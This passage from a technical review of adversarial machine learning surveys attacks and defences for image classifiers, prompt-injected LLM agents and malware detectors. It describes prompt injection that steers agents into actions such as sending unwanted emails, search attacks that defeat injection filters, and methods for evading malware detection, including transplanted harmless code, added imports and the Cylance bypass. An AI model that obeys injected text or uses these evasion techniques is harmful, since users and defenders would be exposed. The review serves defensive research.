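Researchers then began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case of a hidden gradient, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still be weak. Any defence that does show one needs to be tested with a better attack.

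### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

Designers responded to this criticism by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one, reducing the accuracy of most to that of an undefended baseline.

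The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the result does not give the failure rate of defences in general. But Tramèr and colleagues chose them for the variety of their ideas and reported every defence they had selected, so they did not leave out any they failed to break. They sent their findings to the designers before publication. All but one group replied, and those who did accepted that the attacks worked.

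None of these attacks needed a new technique, and all were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another common mistake was to optimise a quantity that did not track success. Suppose an attacker must fool both a classifier and a detector, and maximises the sum of two scores, each positive when its network is fooled. An image that scores +10 on the classifier and −1 on the detector totals 9, while an image that scores +2 on each totals 4. Even a perfect search for the highest total would therefore choose the first image, which the detector catches, over the second, which fools both networks.

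Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. They claimed only that the published tests had not shown the ideas behind the defences to work, not that the ideas were worthless.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training held up better because it makes the attack part of the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state that objective as

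$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a perturbation and $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. As before, $x$ is an input, $y$ its true class, $P$ the distribution of pairs $(x, y)$, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss.

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation that increases the current model's loss the most, and the minimum represents the designer, who chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. The expression being minimised is the same as the error under attack, except that it uses the loss instead of counting mistakes. The loss changes smoothly, so both searches can follow its gradient.

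For each batch of training images, the algorithm attacks the current model by projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the permitted distance of the image and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step, whereas PGD takes many and recomputes the gradient each time.

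The objective gives a guarantee only if the algorithm finds the true maximum, and PGD may not. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together with no outliers, so a better gradient attack probably would not find a much higher loss. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

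Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried, and more than 95% and 64% under transfer attacks. The networks had to be much larger than those that classify only unaltered images well. Athalye and colleagues added that training on one kind of perturbation gives only limited protection against other kinds.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry. In April 2026, a model from 2024 ranked first in the CIFAR-10 category where attacks can change each colour value by up to 8/255. The model, whose training data included 300 million synthetic images, correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The ranking may lag behind current research,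 since the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from this category all date from 2018 to 2024.

The rise in accuracy from 46% to 73.71% is large, and it probably understates the progress because AutoAttack is a demanding test. But the best model on the list still gets about one image in four wrong under attack, compared with one in sixteen without it. The images are also tiny and fall into only ten classes, and the attacker's changes are too small for most people to notice.

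The second-place entry shows why testing with a standard attack is not enough. Its designers added an operation to the leading model, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 75.28%. But an attack that used BPDA to bypass the operation reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the leading model alone.

### A guarantee from random noise

Some researchers tried to end this contest with a proof. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomised smoothing for this purpose, a method that works on large images and builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing classifier $f$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved a stronger guarantee for it. The new classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the input:

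$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Each value in $\varepsilon$ is independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $g(x)$ is the class $c$ that $f$ assigns to the noisy copies most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of this class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The verdict of $g$ then stays the same for every change shorter than

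$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx -1.28$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$,

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

The proof bounds how much a change to the image can affect the vote. When an attacker shifts the image, the noisy copies all shift with it. With two classes, the worst case among classifiers with the same $p_A$ is one whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. The share of copies that $f$ still assigns to the original class is then $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the length of the shift. In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces the share from 90%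 to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the vote is tied. The proof makes no assumption about how $f$ works, so hiding its gradient would not change the guarantee.

For a large network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the defender runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and uses a cautious lower estimate of $p_A$. This leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. If the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error and all of 1,000 copies receive the same class, the guaranteed radius with $\sigma=0.5$ is about 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same class, the radius rises only to about 1.91.

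The defence also considerably reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct verdicts within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered ones. For a radius of 3.0, the guarantee covered 12% of test images, and accuracy on unaltered ones was 44%. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture.

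The guarantee doesn't cover changes longer than $R$. A change of length 0.64 could alter a single colour value by 163 of its 255 steps. But moving each of 150,528 colour values by one step, as the attacker does in the earlier example, is a change of length 1.52, well outside the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that the class probabilities alone can't give a better guarantee, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

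The guarantee also holds when the verdict is wrong. If $g$ misclassifies the original image, it gives the same wrong verdict throughout the certified radius. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image by more than its certified radius, in a way people hardly notice, so that the altered image gets a wrong verdict with a valid radius of its own. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues as an example of an attack on certified defences.

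The distance measure is also a problem in security. Random changes to a program's bytes usually break it, whereas a photograph with added noise is still a photograph. A malware author can also move a program far beyond any such radius by adding a large harmless section.

### Prompt injection and static tests

Research on language models repeated the early mistakes of research on image defences. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email and a calendar) may read and follow as an instruction. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe that designers usually tested defences against prompt injection on fixed collections of known attacks, or with general attack algorithms not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

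They re-examined twelve defences, ten of which address prompt injection. Their threat models are white-box access, black-box access with numerical scores, and black-box access to the generated text alone. In every case they assume the attacker has large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks. In each scenario, the agent is working on a legitimate task for its user when it encounters injected instructions to do something else, such as sending an unwanted email. The automated search starts with a pool of candidate texts. One language model proposes variations, the target system runs them, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The search keeps promising candidates and repeats the cycle for up to 800 queries.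 For some defences, Nasr and colleagues instead trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful texts.

Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters designed to detect injected instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent calls the same tools again, the calls probably came from injected text. The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results for these defences on agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

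| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries when search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
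| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but agents that used it completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Protect AI reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped far fewer attacks. Successful injections often look like routine office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block many harmless messages.

Training models to resist injected instructions did little better. Meta SecAlign is a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B trained for this purpose. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search raised it to 96%. The training had some effect, as the median number of queries rose from 14 for the original model to 37. StruQ, another defence based on training, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested.

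A static test can also fail to distinguish a protected system from an unprotected one. The static attack never succeeded against the agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The search succeeded against the undefended agent in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting reduced this to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, but the rate was 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios, but they did not test this.

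Part of the gap between static and adaptive results comes from the number of attempts. The static figure is based on one fixed template, while the adaptive search succeeds on a scenario if any of its queries works. The 96% figure therefore does not measure how often a single malicious email will succeed.

With agents based on Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON in 76% of scenarios without a description of how the defence worked, and in 95% with a full one. It found text whose effect depended on the task the agent was performing, so the two runs that MELON compares no longer produced matching tool calls.

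### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text and try again. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them.

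This comparison favours the people, because it pools everyone who attempted a scenario and gives the search only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The competition shows that people could find attacks the automated search missed, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

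The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. At 0.4%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. MELON made attacks harder, which is useful if the defender can notice repeated failures. The rates for other defences are hard to interpret. With PromptGuard, for example, the success rate rose for five of the six models, perhaps because people with different levels of skill made the submissions.

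### How realistic the attacker is

Nasr and colleagues do not recommend abandoning filters, which they regard as easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers who send known attack texts without adapting them. A filter that catches these texts reduces the number of successful attacks, but that reduction does not show that the defender is protected against an attacker who adapts.

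The attacker in these experiments arguably had unrealistic advantages. When attacking a filter, the attacker received its verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The attacker could also see the agent's outputs and use a powerful language model to suggest improvements. Someone who hides an instruction in an email may never learn what the recipient's agent did with it, and a long series of failed attempts may alert the defender.

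Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not depend on the attacker having little computing power. Some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in this sense. Athalye and colleagues had similarly argued that an image classifier is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

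The reply is more convincing about computing power than about feedback. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 46 queries or fewer, which many attackers could make. An attacker who can obtain the same filter and a similar model can also practise on a private copy. But in the experiments the search could query the system it was attacking, so the results do not measure how well a text developed on a copy would work on the first attempt against an unfamiliar agent. For a company whose attackers get little feedback, the reported success rates are closer to an upper estimate than a forecast.

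### Limiting what injected text can do

If a model cannot reliably recognise injected instructions, designers can restrict what those instructions are able to change. *Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, which derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. If a user asks for a summary of this week's calendar, the plan is to read the calendar and write a summary, with no step for sending email. A malicious calendar entry containing instructions to send an email then has no effect on the agent's actions, however persuasive it is.

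A fixed plan does not make the data trustworthy, so the same calendar entry could still put a false meeting time into the summary. If the plan includes an email, untrusted data might also influence its recipient or contents. CaMeL therefore attaches restrictions to pieces of data and checks them before each tool call, so that private information cannot go to an unauthorised recipient.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their search experiments because the attack could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. This is evidence for the approach, but it comes from the design rather than from an attempted attack. Nasr and colleagues also warn that such systems suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. For instance, an agent that must follow the instructions in a manager's email cannot settle its plan before reading the email. They suggest testing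 these defences on tasks like this, where the right action depends partly on the data.

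## Malware detectors and the limits on what an attacker can change

A malware author, like a spammer, can make large changes but must keep the malware working. The threat to a detector therefore depends on which changes fool it without breaking the malware.

### What a static detector reads

A static detector examines a file without running it. Some static detectors read the raw bytes. MalConv, a neural network often used in experiments, reads the bytes of a Windows program in order and learns which sequences help identify malware. Other detectors first compute features, such as which operating-system functions a Windows program lists as imports or which permissions an Android app declares. The imports might include functions that encrypt files or open network connections, and the permissions might allow the app to read contacts or send text messages. A detector can also reconstruct a program's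 control flow, the order in which its parts can run, and look for structures common in malware.

DREBIN, an Android malware detector that appears in many studies, records a one for each permission, web address, function call or other component that an app contains, and a zero for each that it lacks. It then adds up the weights of the components present, much as a spam filter adds up the weights of words.

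Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that an attack on such a detector has to succeed on real programs (the problem space), not just on the numbers the classifier receives (the feature space). Let $\varphi$ be the procedure that converts a program $z$ into its features $x=\varphi(z)$. For software, $\varphi$ usually has no gradient and no inverse, so an attacker can't follow the gradient back to the program as they could to the pixels of an image. Different programs can have the same features, and many combinations of features belong to no program. For instance, a list of features could describe a file smaller than the code inside it.

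### Four constraints and the side effects of a change

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that an altered program has to satisfy:

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the program still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers check this with a set of tests.
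- Plausibility means that the program looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any cleaning that the defender does before classification, such as deleting code that never runs.

Together, the constraints define the set $A(x)$ in the formula for error under attack. They also expose weaknesses in earlier attacks. For example, Grosse and colleagues evaded an Android detector by adding entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app still worked, but a defender could undo the attack by ignoring permissions that the code never uses.

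Meeting the constraints often changes features that the attacker meant to leave alone. To add a call to a particular function, the attacker must also supply valid inputs for it and include any code it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features. If $\delta$ is the change the attacker wants and $\eta$ the side effects, the altered program $T(z)$ has the features

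$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta$$

The side effects can raise or lower the malice score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them exactly in advance. The table below shows an invented Android app that makes money by secretly sending text messages to premium-rate numbers. The detector adds up the weights of the features present and flags the app if the total exceeds 1.0.

| Feature | Weight | Original app | Planned change | Actual result |
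|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | +2.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads contacts | +0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows a calendar | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows a map | −1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests location | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The planned change alone would get the app past the detector, but the map code needs permission to use the phone's location, which raises the total back to 1.4. The attacker then has to add another feature with a weight of −0.4 or lower.

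Removing the first feature would reduce the original score to 0.9 in a single step, but the app would stop making money. Adding features is usually easier than removing them, because code that never runs, or an import that nothing calls, leaves the original behaviour intact, whereas a deletion may break something the malware needs. Attackers can sometimes hide a feature while keeping the behaviour, for example by encrypting part of the program and decrypting it when the program runs. However, Pierazzi and colleagues avoided encryption and similar disguises in their attack because these can make an app look more suspicious.

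They also proved two results about how features relate to programs. An evasive program can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier. If such a change exists and the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, then an evasive program must exist. A defender who shows that no permitted change works has therefore also ruled out attacks with real programs, as long as the permitted set covers every change that real programs can produce. An attack that succeeds only on the features proves much less, because there may be no working program with those features.

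### Transplanting harmless code

To show that an attack could meet all four constraints, Pierazzi and colleagues copied pieces of working code and their dependencies from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. They placed each piece behind a condition that is never true but is hard for static analysis to resolve. The added code never runs, so the malware behaves as before, but the detector still counts the added code's features. The researchers estimated each piece's side effects in advance by inserting it into a nearly empty app. They then added the pieces that lowered the detector's score most, leaving out any that would bring in more than one new permission or a permission that Android classifies as dangerous.

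The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. They attacked DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads weight more evenly across features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Every app the attack managed to produce evaded the detector it targeted, usually within minutes. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-transplanting software crashed. The researchers also installed and started the altered apps on an emulated phone, which shows that an app runs but does not test each of its malicious functions.

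Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but it caught far fewer malicious apps than DREBIN before any attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%).

### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs, had shown a similar weakness in July 2019. Researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, studied a copy and found that the model strongly favoured files resembling a certain video game. When they added text from the game to malicious files, without rewriting the malware, the product rated most of the files as harmless. Adding innocent words to spam works on the same principle.

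Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the method worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives a lower rate of over 83% for the 384 files. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. It adds that the attacker would need little effort in either case.

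Skylight Cyber published its findings before the vendor could release a fix. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that the technique was not a universal bypass, because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components and only in certain circumstances. According to the CERT Coordination Center, the vendor added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

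BlackBerry later asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to validate the fix. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and that it could not check BlackBerry's claim that it had fixed the enterprise edition.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that attackers could almost certainly still manipulate enough of the remaining features. It based this on the resemblance between Cylance's network and the image-recognition networks that researchers had fooled, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would restrict attackers more than that of images. Repeating the published attack on the updated product could not show whether other attacks would work. Finding out would require studying the new model for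 other features that it weighted too heavily.

### The evasion competitions

In August 2019, the security company Endgame and its partners ran a public competition that gave entrants 50 malicious Windows programs and full access to three static detectors. Entrants earned a point for each detector that an altered program evaded, up to a maximum of 150, but only if the program still behaved as before when the organisers ran it in an isolated environment. Ceschin and colleagues reported later that year that their team had reached the maximum score. They moved each original program into a part of a new file that normally holds data and added further content around it. Some commercial antivirus engines also missed the altered files.

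In the second competition, in 2020, teams could enter their own detectors, which attackers could query but not inspect. Ceschin's team again got past every detector. They reported that models based on how often features occur were vulnerable to added imports that the program never uses, while models reading raw bytes were vulnerable to simple encodings of the malicious part. The competitions tested what skilled teams could do with a few dozen programs against static detectors, so they do not measure how often ordinary malware authors succeed, or whether a product that also monitors running programs would have stopped the same files.

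### Choosing which imports to add

Malware detectors are still vulnerable to attackers who add unused imports. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) studied how much an attack's success depends on which imports the attacker adds. They collected 3,799 Windows programs, of which 678 were malicious and the rest belonged to five harmless categories, such as office tools and multimedia software. They represented each program by 2,713 features, one for each function it might import. Their detector combined four classifiers and caught 87.5% of malicious programs before the attack.

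The attacker in this study knows which features the detector uses and has similar training data, but does not know the detector's parameters. For each malicious program, the attacker first finds the harmless category it most resembles. A neural network then ranks the imports the program lacks by how much adding each one would help it pass as a member of that category. Because parts of the detector have no usable gradient, the researchers trained the network against a substitute that imitates the detector's outputs.

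They compared this method with adding the chosen category's most common imports and with adding imports at random. The table shows the share of malicious programs the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

| Imports added | Learned choice | Most common in category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Adding random imports made almost no difference, so the attack depends on which imports the attacker picks. With 20 learned additions, 99% of the programs that evaded detection were also assigned to the intended category. The results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports.

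Dautartas and colleagues also added 50 imports to each of ten real malicious files and submitted both versions to VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3. The altered files therefore evaded many products that the attack had not been trained against, but the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the choice of imports. Adding imports also required new sections and a rebuilt import table, and the researchers did not submit files with the same structural changes and randomly chosen imports for comparison.

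The attack may also not be robust to preprocessing. The malware's own code never calls the added functions, so a detector that counted only the imports a program uses might ignore most of them. Dautartas and colleagues did not test this defence or any other hardened detector. They recommend combining static analysis with monitoring running programs, and training detectors on files with added imports.

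### Learning to evade from verdicts alone

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives its Android attacker less information, showing it only whether the target detector classifies an app as malicious or harmless, with no score. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to train against a substitute detector built from different data. At each step, the attacking model either adds a piece of harmless code or submits the app for a verdict. It loses a point for every addition and every failed submission, and earns a large reward for evasion. It learns a general strategy for choosing what to add and when to submit, which it can apply to new apps and detectors.

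The researchers took apps from a collection of 224,965 and tested seven kinds of detector with three sets of features. They tried all 1,764 combinations of substitute and target across two training years, and allowed 20 queries per app. To make the comparison fair, they gave every attack method the same pieces of code and tested only on malware that all the detectors caught before it was altered.

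On average, REPLICANT evaded the target with 78.8% of apps. The method of Pierazzi and colleagues, which had to rely on scores from the substitute, came second with 65.2%. Random choices of what to add and when to submit the app succeeded with 59.4%, so the available pieces of code and the repeated attempts accounted for much of the success. Random imports did almost nothing in the Windows study, but the pieces of code used here came from earlier attack research, which had probably selected them for features typical of harmless apps.

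When the substitute and the target used the same design and features, REPLICANT's success rate rose to 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 queries. Across all combinations, an attacker who adjusted each app to the target's verdicts succeeded 78.8% of the time, while one who reused apps that had fooled the substitute succeeded 43.3% of the time. Part of this gap arises because a reused app gets only one attempt, but the adjusting attacker was ahead within three queries on average, so limiting each user to a few queries would still leave a detector exposed.

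### Hardening a detector by attacking it repeatedly

Adversarial training can also harden malware detectors. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared one round of it with many. They used MAB-malware, an attack tool that tries changes to a Windows program, such as adding sections or harmless content, and learns which work. The many-round version approximates the min-max objective of adversarial training. In each round, the tool attacks the latest detector, and the defender retrains on the evasive files from every earlier round. The process stops when the tool finds few or no new evasive files.

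The study covered three families of malware, each with a separate detector. The table shows the share of malicious test files that MAB-malware got past the detector.

| Malware family | No hardening | One round | Iterated hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of hardening was almost enough for the Mokes detector but did little for DCRat's. Against the DCRat detector, the tool produced 155 new evasive files in each of three successive rounds before its success fell sharply. For Strab, the average number of queries needed for a successful evasion rose from 31 without hardening to 3,118 after repeated hardening. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall for any family.

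Each family had only 250 malicious and 250 harmless files before the split into training and test sets. The rate of 1.89% matches one success in 53 files. For DCRat, the percentages suggest about 50 malicious test files, and an attack with a true success rate of 5.8% would fail on all 50 about one time in twenty. There were also too few harmless files to detect a small rise in the false positive rate, which would matter to a product that scans millions of files. In addition, Jurečková and colleagues had chosen these families because MAB-malware worked well on them.

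McFadden and colleagues hardened their seven Android detectors in 15 rounds, using either REPLICANT or the method of Pierazzi and colleagues to generate the training attacks. They then attacked the hardened detectors with versions of both methods that had full access to the target. The average success rates were:

| Attack used for hardening | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the Pierazzi method |
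|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi method | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening with REPLICANT gave better protection on average against both attacks. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of examples it produces. The Pierazzi method always picks the addition that helps most, so it keeps producing similar examples, whereas REPLICANT tries many different combinations while it learns. However, one of the neural networks they hardened with REPLICANT still let through 51.2% of the apps altered by the Pierazzi method.

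Hardening also reduced performance on unaltered apps. The average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. For Sec-SVM it fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

Both studies tested their hardened detectors against an attacker who could search again for changes that evaded them, which is a stronger test than replaying old evasive files. But the attacker could make only the kinds of change used in training, and a real attacker can invent others. Jurečková and colleagues used the same tool, with the same list of changes, throughout.

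McFadden and colleagues tested this limitation by hardening the detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when restricted to the same half. They then gave it the other half in stages, and its success rate rose to 91.3% with the full set.

The hardened detectors had therefore learned to resist only particular additions. The rates of 0% to 1.89% for the Windows detectors might rise in the same way against a tool that makes other kinds of changes, although nobody has tested that. McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders must repeat adversarial training as attackers gain new methods, just as they update detectors for drift.

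### Scores that added content cannot lower

A monotonic detector protects against additions that nobody foresaw. Its score $s$ satisfies

$$s(x')\ge s(x)\quad\text{whenever } x'_i\ge x_i \text{ for every feature } i$$

so adding a feature can raise the malice score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. In a linear model, the designer achieves this by forbidding negative weights. If the calendar and the map in the invented example had weights of zero, the app's score would never fall below 3.5, whatever the attacker added.

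This restriction makes harmless programs harder to distinguish from malware. A legitimate messaging app that sends texts and reads contacts also scores 3.5, and its calendar and map can no longer lower that score. The designer must either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more malware. Íncer and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 with more than a million programs from VirusTotal. At a false positive rate of 1%, their monotonic detector caught 62% of malware that appeared after its training period, and they estimated the loss compared with an unrestricted detector at about 13%.

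The guarantee also depends on using features whose values cannot fall when a file grows. The number of suspicious imports meets this condition, but the proportion of code in the file does not, because an attacker can lower it by adding pictures. Designers have to give up features that fail the condition, even if they are useful in ordinary detection.

The guarantee also doesn't apply when an attacker hides existing content. One of the three detectors in the 2019 competition was a version of MalConv with non-negative weights, which made it resistant to added bytes. Ceschin's team also evaded this detector because their method hid the original program as well as adding new material around it.

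### Detectors that vote over parts of a file

Other designs provide a certificate, a proven guarantee like that of randomised smoothing. The Gaussian noise used in randomised smoothing would corrupt a program's bytes, so Saha and colleagues proposed a different method in 2023. Their detector splits a file into windows of equal length, classifies each separately and takes a majority vote.

An altered stretch of bytes can affect only the windows that it touches. If a window holds $w$ bytes, a single stretch of $p$ bytes touches at most

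$$\Delta=\left\lceil\frac{p}{w}\right\rceil+1$$

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each window that switches from malicious to harmless takes one vote from one side and gives it to the other, so it reduces the majority by two. With $n_m$ votes for malicious and $n_h$ for harmless, the file therefore remains malicious as long as

$$n_m-n_h>2\Delta$$

Suppose a detector splits a file of one million bytes into 20 windows of 50,000 bytes each and takes a majority vote. If 15 windows look malicious and an attacker changes four of them, at least 11 still look malicious, so the verdict stands. The attacker can therefore overwrite any single stretch of up to 150,000 bytes, which touches at most four windows, without reversing the verdict, whatever they write there and however well they know the model.

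The certificate is less useful against an attacker who makes the file longer. Adding eleven harmless-looking windows would shift the vote to 16 to 15 in favour of harmless, and an attacker can do this without changing the original malware. A detector could instead flag any file with, say, 15 malicious-looking windows, however many others it contains. Adding harmless-looking windows would then not help the attacker, but long harmless files would be more likely to be flagged by mistake. Voting also makes detection harder in ordinary use, since each window shows only part of the program and the evidence of malice may be spread over several.

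Inserting bytes in the middle of a file shifts everything after them. This changes the contents of all the later windows at once, so a certificate for overwritten bytes no longer applies. In 2023, Huang and colleagues addressed this with a detector that makes many copies of a file with bytes deleted at random, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Its certificate covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. With MalConv as the underlying classifier, the certificate guaranteed a correct verdict for 91% of files against any edit of up to 128 bytes, but an added section of harmless content is usually far larger than that.

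## How thirteen changed bytes misled a component of Gmail's malware scanning

An attacker may not have to fool a malware detector if another component decides which detector examines the file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies one such component, Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attachment from its contents. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, made Magika assign files to the wrong type by changing a few bytes.

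### Why Gmail has to know a file's type

Gmail's malware scanning has three stages. Software first compares an attachment with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If nothing matches, file-type classifiers, including Magika, select a specialised scanner for the file. That scanner then looks for one kind of malware, such as malicious PDFs or Windows programs.

The middle stage exists because the specialised scanners need too much computing power to run on every file. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports that Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week. According to Google's *Magika* (2024), a blog post announcing the model's public release, the model has allowed Google to examine 11% more files with its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

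A wrong file type can spare the attacker the hardest stage. Let $r$ be the probability that the router picks the right scanner, $d$ the share of malware that this scanner catches, and $m$ the share that a wrong scanner catches. For malware that matches no signature,

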